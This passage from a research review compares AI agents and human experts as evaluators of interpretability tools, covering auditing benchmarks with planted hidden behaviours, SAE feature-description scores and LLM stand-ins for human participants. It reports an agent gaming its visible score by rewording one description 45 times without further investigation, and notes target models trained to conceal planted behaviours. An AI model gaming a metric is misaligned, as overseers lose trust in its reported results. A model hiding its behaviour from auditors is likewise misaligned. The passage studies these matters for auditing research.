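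Comparing the altered model with the original generally gave the best results, but people who audit a new model often have no original to compare it with. SAEs gave so little usable signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The models had only about a billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

A good score on one set of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence about natural ones. A tool could also do better on natural behaviours, because planted ones can be unusually hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their target models not to disclose the planted behaviour, and most accidental faults don't come with such training. Benchmarks should vary the training method so that a tool cannot score well by detecting the side effects of a single method.

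### Scoring descriptions of features

Planted behaviours test whether a tool leads to the right conclusion about a whole model. In a much more common automated test, a language model reads a short description of a single feature and predicts which texts will activate it. The *detection* score measures how often these predictions are right for whole sentences, and the *fuzzing* score does the same for highlighted tokens.

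Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three ways of writing descriptions for 27 SAE features. Delphi, a standard automatic pipeline, shows a language model some examples that activate the feature and asks it to describe what they have in common. Their own agent could also test hypotheses on new sentences and steer the model being studied. Human experts used Neuronpedia, tried their own prompts and steered the studied model.

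| Who wrote the descriptions | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne nevertheless judge the human descriptions to be better. One feature responded to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The expert listed all three and scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi wrote only "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5 per cent. Another feature predicted that the next word would relate to applications. The expert described this prediction and scored 55 per cent, while Delphi described the preceding text and scored 85.5 per cent.

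Experts who look beyond a feature's strongest activations find a messier pattern and add qualifications that the scoring model seems to have trouble applying. But the experts wrote their descriptions to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria, such as covering edge cases and mentioning effects on the output, so it is not surprising that the descriptions met them. Some descriptions may also have been wrong. Asking other people to predict activations from each description would show which are more useful to human readers.

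The agent's behaviour is a stronger reason to distrust the score. The agent could see its score as it worked, and it began to optimise for it. It reworded its description of one feature 45 times, trying to improve the score by 2 per cent, without investigating the feature any further. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed features that mainly affect the output, because such discoveries did not raise the score. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one outscored both the agent and Delphi.

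Even an honest score may not predict whether a feature is useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each SAE two scores. One was a detection-style score for its descriptions. The other measured how well its features could steer the model, based on whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and remained fluent. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean,

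steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Each rating runs from 0 to 2. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a feature that produces fluent text on the wrong subject gets no credit.

The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that if one SAE has better descriptions than another, it also steers better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities, the correlation was close to zero. Someone choosing an SAE for steering should therefore test its steering rather than rely on how easy its features are to describe.

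### When does an agent's result apply to people?

Researchers have also asked language models to stand in for human participants. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, reran one study of explanations with seven language models in place of people and reproduced most of its conclusions. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies. They checked whether the models ranked the explanations by usefulness in the same order as people had. Agreement averaged 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

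That is encouraging, but less than it seems. Three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank. Half of the six possible orders score positively against any given order, so a random ranking has an even chance of a positive score. Agreement was also lower, at 0.57, in the study where people had used explanations to improve a model. That study most resembles debugging with a visualisation tool, and two of the strongest models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had negative scores on it.

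Kenny and colleagues also work out when a ranking will carry over. A language model does not have to score the same as people. It will put two conditions in the right order as long as

|error in condition 1 − error in condition 2| < |human score in condition 1 − human score in condition 2|

In one of the human studies, people were right 63.6 per cent of the time after one kind of explanation and 61.4 per cent after another. If a model scores 10 points higher than people in the first condition and 11 points higher in the second, it gets 73.6 and 72.4 per cent, and ranks the two explanations in the same order as the human results. If it scores 13 points higher in the second condition instead, it gets 74.4 per cent there and reverses the order.

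This condition is likely to fail when researchers compare a tool with no tool, because some of an agent's advantages apply only when it has the tool. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, an agent with the SAE could request 15 features at each of 32 positions up to five times per question, for a total of up to 2,400 feature labels. A person reading one label every two seconds would need 80 minutes, so even if an agent did well by reading them all, a human user might gain nothing from the tool.

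A tool that doesn't help an agent may still help a person. The agents in these studies received text, not pictures, so the results don't show whether a good diagram would help a person notice a pattern. People might also use a tool that an agent never opens. A strong language model may learn so much from the conversation alone that a tool adds little, whereas a person might miss the same clues and benefit from a prompt to look for them.

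An agent's failure is most informative about people when the tool's output lacks the necessary information. If a set of descriptions almost never includes causal claims, for example, a human reader will not find them there either. Success is most informative when the agent relied on a few items that a person could also have found and read in the time available. Researchers can check for both conditions in the records of the agent's runs.

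AI agents' opinions are a poor substitute for people's. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike than the people, complained less when things went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. A toolmaker who used simulated users instead of people in a satisfaction survey would probably get a better score but learn less about the tool's faults.

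Automated judges can also do well on one task and badly on another. In the two-photograph test of feature pictures, software predicted people's accuracy closely. But CLIP, a network that matches images with text, performed worse and less consistently than people on Casper and colleagues' trigger test. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to test explanations at scale, describes the models as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

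### The case for testing with agents

Researchers can run some studies with AI agents that they could not run with people. An expert who has learned the flaw planted in a model cannot take the same test again with a different tool, while an agent can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, but four teams are too few to compare the 13 sets of tools that AuditBench compares.

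Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of one complete investigation of a surprising behaviour at about $1.90. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or roughly $6,000 to $28,000 for all 16,000 or so features in the SAE they used. A person spending only ten minutes on each feature would need more than 2,700 hours.

Agents are also becoming users of these tools. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one agent finds features linked to a category of text, another proposes and tests explanations, and a third coordinates them. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability agents among the field's applications to safety. If a tool is intended for agents, testing it with agents is what Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation, and a study with humans would be a substitute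 for that test.

A tool made for AI agents may not need a visual display, since a searchable list could serve an agent as well as a diagram. But most lists of requirements for visualisation tools came from interviews with people and describe what people should be able to see and understand. A study with agents can show that the information behind a display is useful, but the tool's makers would still have to test the display itself on people.
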